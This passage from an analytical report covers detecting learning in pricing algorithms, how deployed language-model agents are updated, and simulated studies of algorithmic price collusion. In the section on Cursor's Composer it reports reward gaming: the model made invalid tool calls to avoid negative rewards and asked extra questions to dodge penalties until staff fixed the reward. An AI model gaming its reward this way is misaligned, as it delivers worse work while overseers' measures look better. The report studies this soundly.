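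The CMA's blog post *AI and collusion* (2026) says that airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades, and that the agency's work in 2018 and 2021 showed how integral these systems had already become to many businesses. This long history does not by itself show that the algorithms learned, since Calzolari and Hanspach note that hotels and airlines used fixed rules for much of that time. The CMA has since studied how different sectors use dynamic pricing, partly because AI could make the practice more common and more sophisticated. It describes that project as an attempt to understand the practice, not an enforcement investigation.

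Authorities in France, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Norway and Sweden have also published policy papers on algorithms and competition, according to Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, who cite a 2024 OECD report. The European Commission is preparing a study of modern pricing and the risks of collusion, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would show how many stations have such software and whether rivals in the same town use the same program. This matters for selection because competition between neighbours with the same program and settings cannot favour one learning rule over another. Researchers cannot tell from the German field data whether stations are in that position or use different programs.

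### Why prices rarely reveal learning

Suppose a petrol station charges 2 cents a litre more than its cheapest neighbour from January to March, 3 cents more from April to June, and 4 cents more from July. Anyone with the prices can work out the three gaps and when they changed. At least four different processes could have produced this pattern, and each would leave different records inside the firm or its supplier.

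| What happened | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The manager read the accounts each quarter and raised the setting | A parameter log with the manager's name beside each change |
| The supplier released new default settings | Release dates, with the same change at other clients on the same day |
| The supplier refitted the station's demand model each quarter | The dates of each fit, the data that went into it and the resulting values |
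| The program tried several gaps and kept the most profitable | A schedule of experiments, with the gaps it tried and the profit from each |

A fifth possibility is that nothing in the program changed. A fixed rule might depend on something outsiders cannot see, such as the station's contract with its fuel supplier.

In all four cases in the table, past results may have influenced the price. The cases differ in who or what learned from those results, and only in the last case would a copy of the program inherit the procedure for finding the next gap.

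Our first test for learning compares how an agent acts in the same situation after different results. Researchers can rarely apply it to price data, because the same combination of costs, rivals' prices and demand seldom recurs. The results are usually missing as well. Assad and colleagues had detailed prices but no data on demand, so they could see that a station had cut its price but not how much more petrol it then sold.

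Prices are a poor guide to whether a program is learning in use. A program that experiments with random prices will sometimes depart from its usual pattern for reasons unrelated to costs or rivals, but a fixed rule can include random variation too. A learning program that has finished exploring, or that explored in a simulation, may show no such departures. The level of prices is no better guide, because Brown and MacKay show that simple algorithms can raise prices without learning to collude.

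A regulator that could run the program would not need to rely on past prices. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated scenarios to see what strategies they use. Regulators could also apply both of our tests for learning this way. They could give one copy of the program a history in which products sold well at high prices, another a history in which they sold badly at high prices, and a third no history. They could then start all three in the same market situation and compare their prices and later profits.

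Even with full access, an audit of an agent's data and learning algorithm may not reveal whether it has learned to charge more than the competitive price, according to work by Hartline and others that Douglas and colleagues cite. It is easier to tell whether the program updates itself at all. A log of its stored values, with the time and source of each change, would normally show this.

To study selection, a researcher would also need to know which shops kept, extended or cancelled each program, and what they earned with it. Such records are hard to get. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that information about firms' pricing technologies and their adoption of new software is rarely available, and petrol-pricing suppliers are secretive about their customers.

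### Language models that propose prices

Less is known about the commercial use of language models to set prices. Bichler and colleagues, who simulated language-model sellers, report that researchers or companies have proposed such systems for online shops. They also cite generative AI suppliers that publish template designs for commerce agents. In these designs, a merchant's agent connects to the systems for the catalogue, stock, prices and advertising campaigns. The agent can prepare a price change, which an operator then approves or rejects.

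A blueprint shows that a supplier considers the design workable, but not how many shops use it or how often operators approve its suggested prices. A survey like Calzolari and Hanspach's might not count such agents either, because it left out software that only suggests prices.

When an operator approves prices, it is harder to tell whether the agent has learned. If an agent on a frozen model keeps proposing €45 for a pair of headphones, and after a few weeks the operator starts changing this to €48, the shop's prices have improved with experience, but the agent may be unchanged. If the harness saves the operator's corrections and the resulting sales to memory, the agent may begin to propose €48 itself. Customers would see the same price in both cases, so a log would have to record each proposal, the operator's decision and what the agent had in memory at the time to tell them apart.

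Bichler and colleagues note that asking a language model for every price is expensive, particularly for cheap goods, so they also tested a version in which the model plans many periods ahead and a simpler program carries out the plan. From the outside, a shop that worked this way would look like one where somebody sets the pricing rule by hand and occasionally adjusts it.

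## How language-model agents in use are updated

The update formula for retraining covered only a model's weights θ. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) adds the state s that the harness keeps outside the weights, such as prompts and saved notes. If e is the experience the agent has just gathered, an update has the form

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

and may change the weights, the saved state or both. In most documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the model's developer changes θ every few months, and people at the firm that runs the agent change s by hand.

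### Agents in production

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that already serve real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and six with pilots, and separately surveyed 306 practitioners online. They kept the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

According to their abstract, 70% of production agents rely on models without weight tuning. This figure comes from the interviews, where 14 of the 20 teams used models as the developer supplied them. Five teams fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Three of those did so only for clients with suitable data and enough at stake to justify the cost. One team, which works on scientific discovery, used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 20 teams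 used closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. The teams with open models chose them for reasons such as workloads that would have cost too much on a closed model, or rules against sharing sensitive data.

Two teams said that existing models already did what they needed. Others said that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning take a lot of work, much of which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. Privacy can also keep an agent's experience out of the model's weights. One team, whose agent handles medical records, has a contract that forbids the model provider from training on its users' data, so the agent's experience there cannot influence the provider's next release.

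Of the 53 survey respondents who answered a question about how they wrote prompts, 34% wrote them by hand and 45% wrote them by hand with some help from a language model. Only 9%, or about five systems, used a prompt optimizer, a program that tries out variants of a prompt and keeps those that score well. Similarly, only one of the 20 teams interviewed had explored automatic optimization.

A handwritten prompt can still improve with experience, but the people who edit it decide how that experience changes it. Pan and colleagues found several teams that start with a set of questions and correct answers, collect users' interactions, and extend the set after experts review those interactions. Another team adjusts its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback.

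Replacing those people with an automatic rule would be hard wherever results arrive late. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, may get its first real feedback only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. It would be easier in programming, because code either passes its tests or fails them.

The sample was not random. Pan and colleagues found teams to interview by starting with their own professional network and working outwards, and most of those teams are in the Americas. They distributed the survey through Berkeley events and social media. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 48% to 85%. The researchers present their figures as qualitative evidence, not as estimates of how common each practice is. The study does not compare the earnings of tuned and untuned agents, so the popularity of untuned models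 does not show that competition favoured them.

### Version names and retirement dates

When a team runs its agent on a closed model, the model developer's version policy determines when the weights can change. Anthropic promises never to alter the weights behind a model ID. For models before the Claude 4.6 generation, it also accepts shorter names, called aliases, which point to the most recent snapshot, so the weights behind an alias can change. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". It also offers names ending in "latest", which switch to a new model at every release after two weeks' notice by email.

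A model's name can also be redirected to a different model when the original shuts down. In March 2026, Google retired Gemini 3 Pro Preview and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If a shop's pricing agent had used the old name, the shop's prices might have changed overnight even though nobody there had edited anything.

Providers eventually retire fixed model versions. Anthropic promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Amazon, which resells other companies' models through its Bedrock service, keeps a model available for at least six months after labelling it legacy, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

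A model's release and shutdown dates limit how long competition can act on the agents that share it. OpenAI's first GPT-5 snapshot is dated 7 August 2025, and the company set its shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months later. A retailer that reviewed its agents every quarter could fit five reviews into that time. At shutdown, every agent on that model has to move to another one, whether or not it is profitable. The shutdown therefore does not itself favour any of the retailer's prompts, but it may change which of them works best.

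OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and the new model before switching. Pan and colleagues describe one team that keeps old models running alongside new ones because its prompts and tests fit the old models' behaviour and can fail on a newer model.

Fine-tuned weights are even easier to lose. When OpenAI shuts down a model, the models fine-tuned from it shut down too, so a firm that put its experience into those weights has to start again from its training data. In May 2026 OpenAI also stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to create new jobs through its self-service platform. Notes and prompts belong to the firm and can move to another model, though they may work less well there.

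### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding models are the main documented exception to releases every few months. The company began with Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types. Cursor reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The company says it trains Tab on which suggestions users accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. It says this training led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

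Cursor next applied this method to Composer, its model that edits whole projects and runs commands. In the five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe, the editor records how users respond to the current version, and a training run then adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it only if it has not become significantly worse at anything. The next cycle starts with data from the new version.

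The short interval matters because it keeps the training data *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data, or very nearly. If training took a week and users had moved to a much later version by then, the rewards would be for choices that the later version might no longer make. Jackson and colleagues say that training on such old data would be harder and could push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

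Updating a model every five hours takes a lot of data as well as speed, because the rewards are noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. Cursor can fill a batch within hours because so many people use its editor. A shop that makes 40 sales a day could not keep to that schedule, even with the same software.

Cursor ran A/B tests to see whether the method worked. It reports that with the improved Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code more often (+2.28%), users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages less often (−3.13%), and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Its post does not give the number of users, the margins of error, or the number of five-hour cycles the improvement took. It also does not explain whether the percentages are relative. If they are, an edit survival rate of 80% would have risen to 81.8%.

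### Two ways the reward went wrong

Composer also learned some things that Cursor did not want. It often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command, and at first Cursor discarded every training example with an invalid call. A valid attempt that failed could earn a negative reward, but an invalid call never could, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

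In the second, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it earned no penalty for code it did not write. Asking a clarifying question was therefore safer than making a risky edit, and Composer started to ask more questions and edit less. Jackson and colleagues say its editing rate would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Staff noticed the trend and changed the reward function.

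Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people use the model, because a user with work to finish notices bad help, while a simulated test records a higher score. That seems plausible for broken tool calls. But users often welcome clarifying questions, so they may not complain when a model asks slightly too many, and staff monitoring caught this case.

In both episodes the weights changed automatically in response to rewards, while people changed the procedure that produced the rewards. A rival that copied Cursor's original procedure would have inherited both faults, but could have avoided them by copying the corrected version instead.

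### Short retraining cycle or learning in use?

Suppose a programmer rejects one of Composer's edits at 10 a.m. The next edit comes from the same weights, so Composer can respond to the rejection only through its context. If Cursor releases a new version at 3 p.m., the new weights may reflect that rejection, combined with other users' reactions in the same batch.

Cursor retrains Composer on a short cycle, but over a longer period this is hard to tell from online learning. A firm that reviewed its coding agents every quarter would be comparing Composer, which had improved from live results, with agents that had stayed the same. If the firm kept Composer because of that improvement, it would be rewarding Cursor's update procedure, even though no learning had taken place on the firm's own computers.

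Everyone on the current version of Composer gets the same weights, so one software company can contribute far more data than another and still gain no private advantage from it.

This could change. Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work. The startup Datawizz (2026) already advertises a retraining service that builds on a customer's own results. In its customer-support example, the service treats an employee's correction to a suggested reply as a sign of which answer is better, and a reopened ticket as a failure. The customer's team then trains an update and tests it against recent traffic before release. Datawizz calls the product Continuous Learning but describes it as "configurable, not always-on". Its announcement reports no results.

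Other developers can also copy the general method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software for a similar loop, in which users accept or reject a coding agent's suggestions, the model trains on their choices, and the updated model goes into production only if it does well in an A/B test. Whether a competitor using this software would get results like Cursor's depends on how many users the competitor has.

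Longer tasks may slow the cycle. Composer now gets feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cursor would then have fewer results to learn from, but it would learn more from each because the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

### Large developers in late 2026

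The biggest developers still describe a slower routine, in which they release updates as new models. In November 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6.2 models under new names in its changelog, and Anthropic still promised on its versioning page that the weights for each model ID would stay fixed. The abstract for NeurIPS's *Workshop on Towards Test-Time Continual Learning Agents* (2026) states that today's frontier models are frozen at deployment.

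Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The models on sale are frozen, but he could still be right, because a laboratory could have solved the problem without releasing the result.

Version policies also don't rule out continuous updates everywhere. They cover models that customers call by name, and a company could update the model inside its own app more often without announcing each change. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complained that there is little transparency about how often deployed models change. It also warned that frequent updates from live use could gradually erode a model's training to refuse harmful requests, because that training sits in the same weights as the model's other abilities. If users who object to a refusal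 usually have a good reason, a model that trains on their satisfaction may learn to refuse less often, even without an attack.

### Memory in products

Products can remember things without changing a model's weights. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the Oxford post explains, it looks the name up and reads it as part of its context. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer notes. The company may use such feedback to train a later model.

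Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a 2026 newsletter article, counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on agents that improve with use. According to the article, part of this is already arriving in systems that save useful memories, study records of past work, rewrite their own instructions and test the proposed changes, with a person to approve them. Such changes are fairly cheap, and a firm can read and undo them. Regular weight updates are harder to trust, because the firm would have to make sure that the model had not forgotten something important, leaked private data or learned from deliberately planted bad examples.

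A frozen model with saved notes can pass the two behavioural tests for learning, although the NeurIPS abstract describes the adaptation produced by prompts, retrieval and memory as only apparent, "rather than genuine internal learning".

Some people think that notes and context could make weight updates unnecessary. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their argument that, although new employees often need six months to become useful, a model with a large enough context could keep all six months of experience in that context. The essay's own complaint is that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. A longer history does not always help, as the 2016 maze network showed.

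### Playbooks that grow with use

Researchers have tested how much a frozen model's performance can improve with better notes. An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent that updated its memory after each attempt at a task in a simulated science laboratory. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 percentage points higher than an earlier agent that reflected on its failures. Notes from earlier tasks also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

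Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, report that a model that rewrites all its notes after every task may suddenly shorten them once they grow long, losing most of what they contained. They call this *context collapse*, and it works much like an unintended reset. In one run with an earlier method, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes.

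The researchers' own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It uses a model whose weights stay fixed in three roles. As the Generator, the model attempts the task. As the Reflector, it looks for lessons in the record of the attempt, and as the Curator, it writes them down as short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a list called a playbook. Each entry has counters for how often it helped and how often it misled the agent, and a further step removes near-duplicates. An old lesson therefore stays until a specific edit changes or removes it.

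One test used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email and files, which the agent operates by writing code. Lessons from a task could be added to the playbook only after the agent had attempted that task. Averaged over four measures of success, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 42.4% without a playbook, 56.1% with one that started empty, and 59.5% with one that started with lessons from separate training tasks. The agent never saw the correct solutions, but it could see whether its code ran.

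In two financial tasks, the results depended more on the feedback.

| Task | No playbook | Playbook, with correct answers as feedback | Playbook, without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling items in financial reports | 70.7% | 76.7% | 67.3% |
| Calculating with financial formulas | 67.5% | 76.5% | 78.5% |

On the labelling task, the playbook made the agent worse when it wasn't given the right answers. The agent had 139 possible labels and little way of knowing when it had chosen wrongly, so it could save a mistake as a lesson and repeat it. On the formula task, the agent improved even without the answers. The same learning rule can therefore raise or lower performance, depending on what the agent can observe about its results.

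A pricing agent would be somewhere in between. It sees its profit after every period but usually not what another price would have earned, and a good week may have nothing to do with the price. If it wrote "€48 works well" after a lucky week, that lesson could stay in the playbook for months. Counters would help only if the agent could later tell that the advice had cost it money.

The cost of a long context may be less of a problem for playbooks. In a test with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of the input came from a cache of already-processed text, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. A shop could therefore afford a longer history than it could at the full price per token, provided that most of the text stays the same from one call to the next.

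ACE uses a fixed procedure for turning results into notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method that can change this procedure too. The method keeps skills, which are written instructions for building a context. One loop revises the skills, while a second follows them to learn from attempts at the task. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. A skill of this kind is a learning disposition that a firm can copy as a file. In the experiment, though, an automatic search revised the skills using a performance score, and no agent had to survive in a market.

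### Weight updates behind a chat interface

A customer's experience could also go into weights that only that customer uses. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a prototype that makes this technically possible. The customer's harness sends requests to an ordinary chat interface. The system saves each conversation with a reward, and a separate process continually trains on random batches of the saved conversations. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's behavior. The server loads each new adapter while it continues to answer requests.

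This is much closer to online learning than Cursor's cycle. Training happens in small batches, and the published procedure has no release test between an update and its use. The results of an agent's last few conversations may already affect its next one. The model's name and original weights could stay the same, so a log that recorded only the model version would not show the change.

Fallah and colleagues tested the system on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, which had to obey several complicated rules while an attacker model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five groups of 20, saved Qwen3-8B's weights after each group, and tested every saved version on all five groups.

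| Method | Final success rate | Average loss on earlier groups |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2% | – |
| Earlier examples in context | 24.1% | 8.9 points |
| Adapter, least successful training method | 43.9% | 8.3 points |
| Adapter, most successful training method | 75.2% | 4.2 points |

In the *CLaaS* comparison, learning through weights clearly did better than learning through context, while Mirtaheri and colleagues found the reverse in most of their tasks. The attacker may explain part of the difference, since a list of old attacks is of limited use against someone who keeps inventing new ones. The kind of context matters too, because *CLaaS* used earlier examples rather than a playbook like ACE's. Both studies used small models, so neither shows which method would work better with a large model in a market.

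The settings of the learning rule also made a large difference. The system can use each conversation for several updates, which gets more out of limited data. With one training method, results improved as the time a conversation could stay in the store was raised to 25 updates, but broke down at 50 because the old conversations no longer matched the model's current behavior. The most successful method still worked at 50. If two firms bought the same service, started with the same model and had similar customers, but chose different settings, one firm's agent could therefore learn well while the other's got worse.

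A supplier could keep a separate adapter for each customer, because each adapter is small compared with the model, though Fallah and colleagues do not test this. A hundred shops using one base model would then have a hundred different sets of learned weights. As with the Q-table, a copy of an agent would inherit what the agent had learned only if the shop copied the adapter as well as the settings. The experiment used one expensive graphics processor for training and another for answering requests, so a learning agent would also have to earn back that cost. If the supplier replaced the base model, the old adapter would generally not fit the new model, and the agent would have to learn again from whatever conversations the supplier had kept.

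## Experiments with pricing algorithms frozen after training

An owner can turn a Q-learning program into a fixed policy by switching off its updates and keeping its table. Researchers have done this in simulated markets, which lets us compare the same trained programs with updating on and off. The difference is largest when a program competes against a rival it did not train with.

### How two Q-learners come to charge high prices

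*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the simulated market that most later studies use. In each period, two sellers each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each seller's program has a table with a row for every possible pair of prices from the last period (the state) and a column for every price it can choose, which makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. The programs update their tables as the headphone shop does, with a discount factor of 0.95.

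At first the programs pick nearly all their prices at random, and this exploration fades. The chance of a random price in period t is

ε = e^(−βt)

If β is 0.000004, a value Calvano and colleagues use for much of their analysis, the chance of experimenting is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to 2% after a million. Neither program can settle while the other is still experimenting, because each one's profit depends on the other's price.

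The *collusion index* measures how far the sellers have got from competition towards monopoly:

index = (average profit − equilibrium profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

Equilibrium profit is what the sellers earn in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own price in a single period. Joint-monopoly profit is the most they could earn if they set prices together. In this market these profits are about 0.223 and 0.337 per seller, so an average profit of 0.32 gives an index of 0.85.

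Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate α, with 1,000 runs of each, and the index was between 0.70 and 0.90. Nobody had told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. When the researchers lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, which gave future profit much less weight, the index fell to 0.16. They take this as a sign that the threat of later losses keeps prices high. However, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report that Abada and others found no collusion among Q-learners that explored enough.

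### Frozen or still updating

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn separated training from use. They trained pairs of Q-learners in a version of this market with 20 prices, with 250 runs at each of eight cost levels. Then they took one program from each of two runs that differed only in their random seed, and had these two programs, which had not trained together, compete.

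| Partner | Updating | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| The one from training | Finished | 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs |
| A stranger | Off | About 0 on average, however long they play |
| A stranger | On, without random exploration | Low at first but above 0, then fairly high once prices settle |

The last two rows had the same starting tables, market and costs, and differed only in the updating. That difference determined whether customers eventually paid competitive prices or high ones.

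Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the frozen test with 1,024 trained pairs and the original 15 prices. Their index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 random matchings, and in 7.4% of the matchings prices were below the equilibrium level. They base the index on prices instead of profits, which gives lower numbers. For example, if both sellers charge a price two-thirds of the way from equilibrium to monopoly, they earn about 86% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing.

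A study of two programs that learn together describes a product that its developer freezes at release only if the product keeps facing its training partner. This could happen if one supplier trained two programs together and sold them to competing shops. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) found in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that pairs trained together reached an index above 0.80 with little or no further updating. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) find that high prices are hard to reach when sellers choose different learning settings, but suggest that a shared pretrained algorithm could restore them.

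*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) matches a frozen product better. The program in its laboratory experiment had already learned its strategy by playing against other algorithms, and did not change it during the experiment.

### Policies fitted to one rival

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to *overfitting*, in which a program learns the particular details of its training and not something more general. Here, the detail is the rival it trained with. Many different pairs of policies can support the same high price, but they respond differently when something disturbs that price.

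A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose A and B trained together, and so did C and D. There are three prices, and each program reacts to the last pair of prices like this:

| Last prices | A and B charge | C and D charge |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| Different from each other | Middle | Low |
| Equal, but not high | High | High |

If someone disturbs the prices of A and B, both move to the middle price and then back to the high one. C and D move to the low price first, and also recover in two periods. If A is matched with C and they start at different prices, A charges the middle price and C the low one. Their prices differ again, so they repeat this forever. Each can return to the high price only with a partner that moves to the same intermediate price.

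The trained programs failed in much the same way. Eschenbaum and colleagues show examples in which two pairs had settled on the same high price in training. When one program from each pair was matched with the other, the new pair could end up with any of several outcomes, none of them the old price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that matching programs from pairs with the same price didn't help on average either (an index of 0.138).

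The programs also did worse when the rival's costs differed from those in training. Eschenbaum and colleagues set up demand so that the change in costs left the available profits unchanged and a program needed only to shift its prices. The index still dropped by 72% on average, and the lower-cost seller got most of what remained. When the programs continued to update, both sellers' shares of the possible extra profit recovered to between 0.65 and 0.88.

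The one exception came when Eschenbaum and colleagues let each program see only its own last price. Frozen programs then did as well with new rivals as they had in training. The index was high only in the settings with higher costs, but it stayed high there when the rivals were new. The researchers say that the restriction forces programs to learn simpler patterns. Another reason is that a frozen program that sees only its own last price cannot react to its rival, so a new rival cannot change what it charges.

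In this version, updating the programs in the new market produced worse results than leaving them frozen. Whether to freeze or update a program therefore depends on the inputs it receives. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms, since a shared decision to restrict the inputs might keep prices high even if each firm trains its algorithm separately.

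### How long recovery takes

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* reports that training always took more than a million periods and averaged over two million. It also concludes that an algorithm paired with a rival it had not trained with recovers too slowly for a real market. Later work suggests that recovery can be much quicker than training, although still slow for a shop.

Calvano and colleagues also ran a rematching test, in which the algorithms kept updating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the index in that test dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Luo and colleagues put the recovery time at roughly 40,000 rounds. In their own experiments, pairs of algorithms that had not trained together reached about 0.70 within 10,000 rounds when both sellers had the same costs and the learning rate was very fast, at 0.5. They compare their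 rounds with Amazon's repricing, which they put at one update every 15 minutes. At that pace, 40,000 rounds would take about 417 days and 10,000 rounds about 104 days.

| Stage | Periods | Time at one price every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with a stranger, fast learning rate (Luo and colleagues) | 10,000 | 3.5 months |
| Partial recovery with a stranger (Calvano and colleagues) | About 40,000 | 14 months |
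| Training from scratch, middle settings (Calvano and colleagues) | 850,000 | 24 years |
| Training from scratch, average (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*) | Over 2 million | Over 57 years |

Calvano and colleagues point out that prices start to rise well before training is complete, so the last two rows overstate the wait for the first gains. But a real shop usually has more than 15 prices to choose from. After two million periods of training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's price-based index was 0.64 with 15 prices but 0.24 with 100, because the same amount of exploration had to cover many more situations.

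*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that learners built on neural networks reached collusive strategies faster than Q-learning did, though only in some runs.

Short tests can miss the benefit of updating. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a trained Q-learner competed against a seller run by a language model in ten runs of up to 1,000 periods each. Sustained collusion did not emerge, whether the Q-learner was frozen or still updating. The runs may have been too short for the updates to matter, or the two kinds of seller may be too different to coordinate.

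A firm can also freeze its program between releases and revise it at each one. In theory, prices can still be high. Wang and Wu model players who keep their policies fixed within an epoch. They prove that firms competing over quantities end up with profits above the one-shot equilibrium if they are patient enough, remember enough and can observe each other accurately enough. Their learning rule is not Q-learning, and the result describes the very long run.

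### Whether the high prices rest on punishment

Calvano and colleagues think their programs learned to punish price cuts. When they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. If they are right, a frozen program can still defend against undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in their frozen pairs but doubt the explanation. When they forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival still responded with a cut in 960 of 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, the programs returned to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point, so their return after a price cut is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The researchers also matched each program with a simple scripted rival that cooperated by charging a high price until the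 program undercut it, and then charged the equilibrium price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it.

The two teams also disagree about how much a rival could gain. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their runs with the settings they studied most closely, the two programs were playing best responses to each other along the path they had settled on. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one of 1,024 pairs. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy lost money in 92% of their pairs, but the best long-run plan against a partner's frozen table raised profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test could not detect such plans because it considered only single departures. Their shorter training may explain part of the gap, since the average gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies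 were stable, as in the original study.

The researchers needed the partner's whole table to calculate the best plan, and a competitor would not normally have it. But a frozen table stays the same for as long as the product is on sale, so a rival that keeps experimenting has time to discover some of its weaknesses. If the seller updates too, the rival's plan may stop working before it has earned back the cost of the experiments.

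### Which learning rate earns most

Luo and colleagues come closest to measuring whether one learning disposition earns more in the market than another. They trained 1,000 policies and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they did against a rival that exploited them. They then gave the policies different learning rates and matched them with policies they had not trained with. The scores below are a seller's average profit after 10,000 rounds against an even mix of the study's ten strategies, on the scale of the collusion index.

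| Trained policy | Both sellers' costs | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colludes but easy to exploit | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Colludes and hard to exploit | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Colludes but easy to exploit | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Colludes and hard to exploit | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

An easily exploited policy earns more if it updates quickly, while a robust policy gains much less from fast updating and, with the lower costs, does better if it hardly changes. Copying the top earners could therefore favour fast learners or nearly frozen programs, depending on what the programs had learned before release. Luo and colleagues scored the programs in matchups but did not let any of them spread or disappear.

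High prices did not last when one seller had costs of 1.0, the other had costs of 0.8, and each chose the strategy that served it best. The lower-cost seller preferred competitive policies, mostly with very slow updating. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 0.76 with an even larger cost difference, but their sellers had trained together with the same learning settings.

The main difficulty for the retailer that copies its best agent each quarter is that a frozen Q-learner's high profit depends partly on the rival it trained with. Suppose the top agent's profit index of 0.85 is due to that rival. When the retailer copies the agent's Q-table to a product with a different competitor, the copy earns little more than the equilibrium profit. If the copy keeps updating at a fast rate and sets one price every 15 minutes, it might recover in about three and a half months, slightly after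 the next quarterly review.

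## Experiments with frozen language models as competing sellers

A frozen Q-learner cannot correct its trained prices in a new market, but a frozen language model can read a record of that market, so its prices may improve while its weights stay the same. Simulated contests can test whether reading the record earns more than updating stored values after every sale. They also help show which rule a model follows and whether different agents follow different rules.

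### Exploration and regret

Bandit problems are the simplest test of learning from feedback. Researchers describe the options in words, list the choices and rewards so far in the prompt, and ask the model to choose again. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) ran this test on ordinary language models, unlike Laskin and colleagues, who had trained their transformer for the purpose. According to *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025), the models of that time largely failed at such tasks but could manage them if the prompt contained a short statistical summary of the history. In that paper's own tests, models chose well from past results on small tasks and worse on moderate-sized ones.

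*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compared GPT-4 with UCB and Thompson sampling on two-armed bandits. Unless the prompt told GPT-4 to explore, it often committed early to the worse arm. It also struggled when the average rewards of the arms differed by only 0.2. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may explore better. Developers can also train models to explore. *EVOLvE* (2024) reports that small models fine-tuned on examples of optimal exploration explored better than larger models.

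Researchers often score an agent in a market by its regret, that is, by how much more the best single price would have earned. If the agent charges pₜ in period t, its rival charges rₜ, and π is the agent's profit, then

regret = max over p of Σ π(p, rₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, rₜ)

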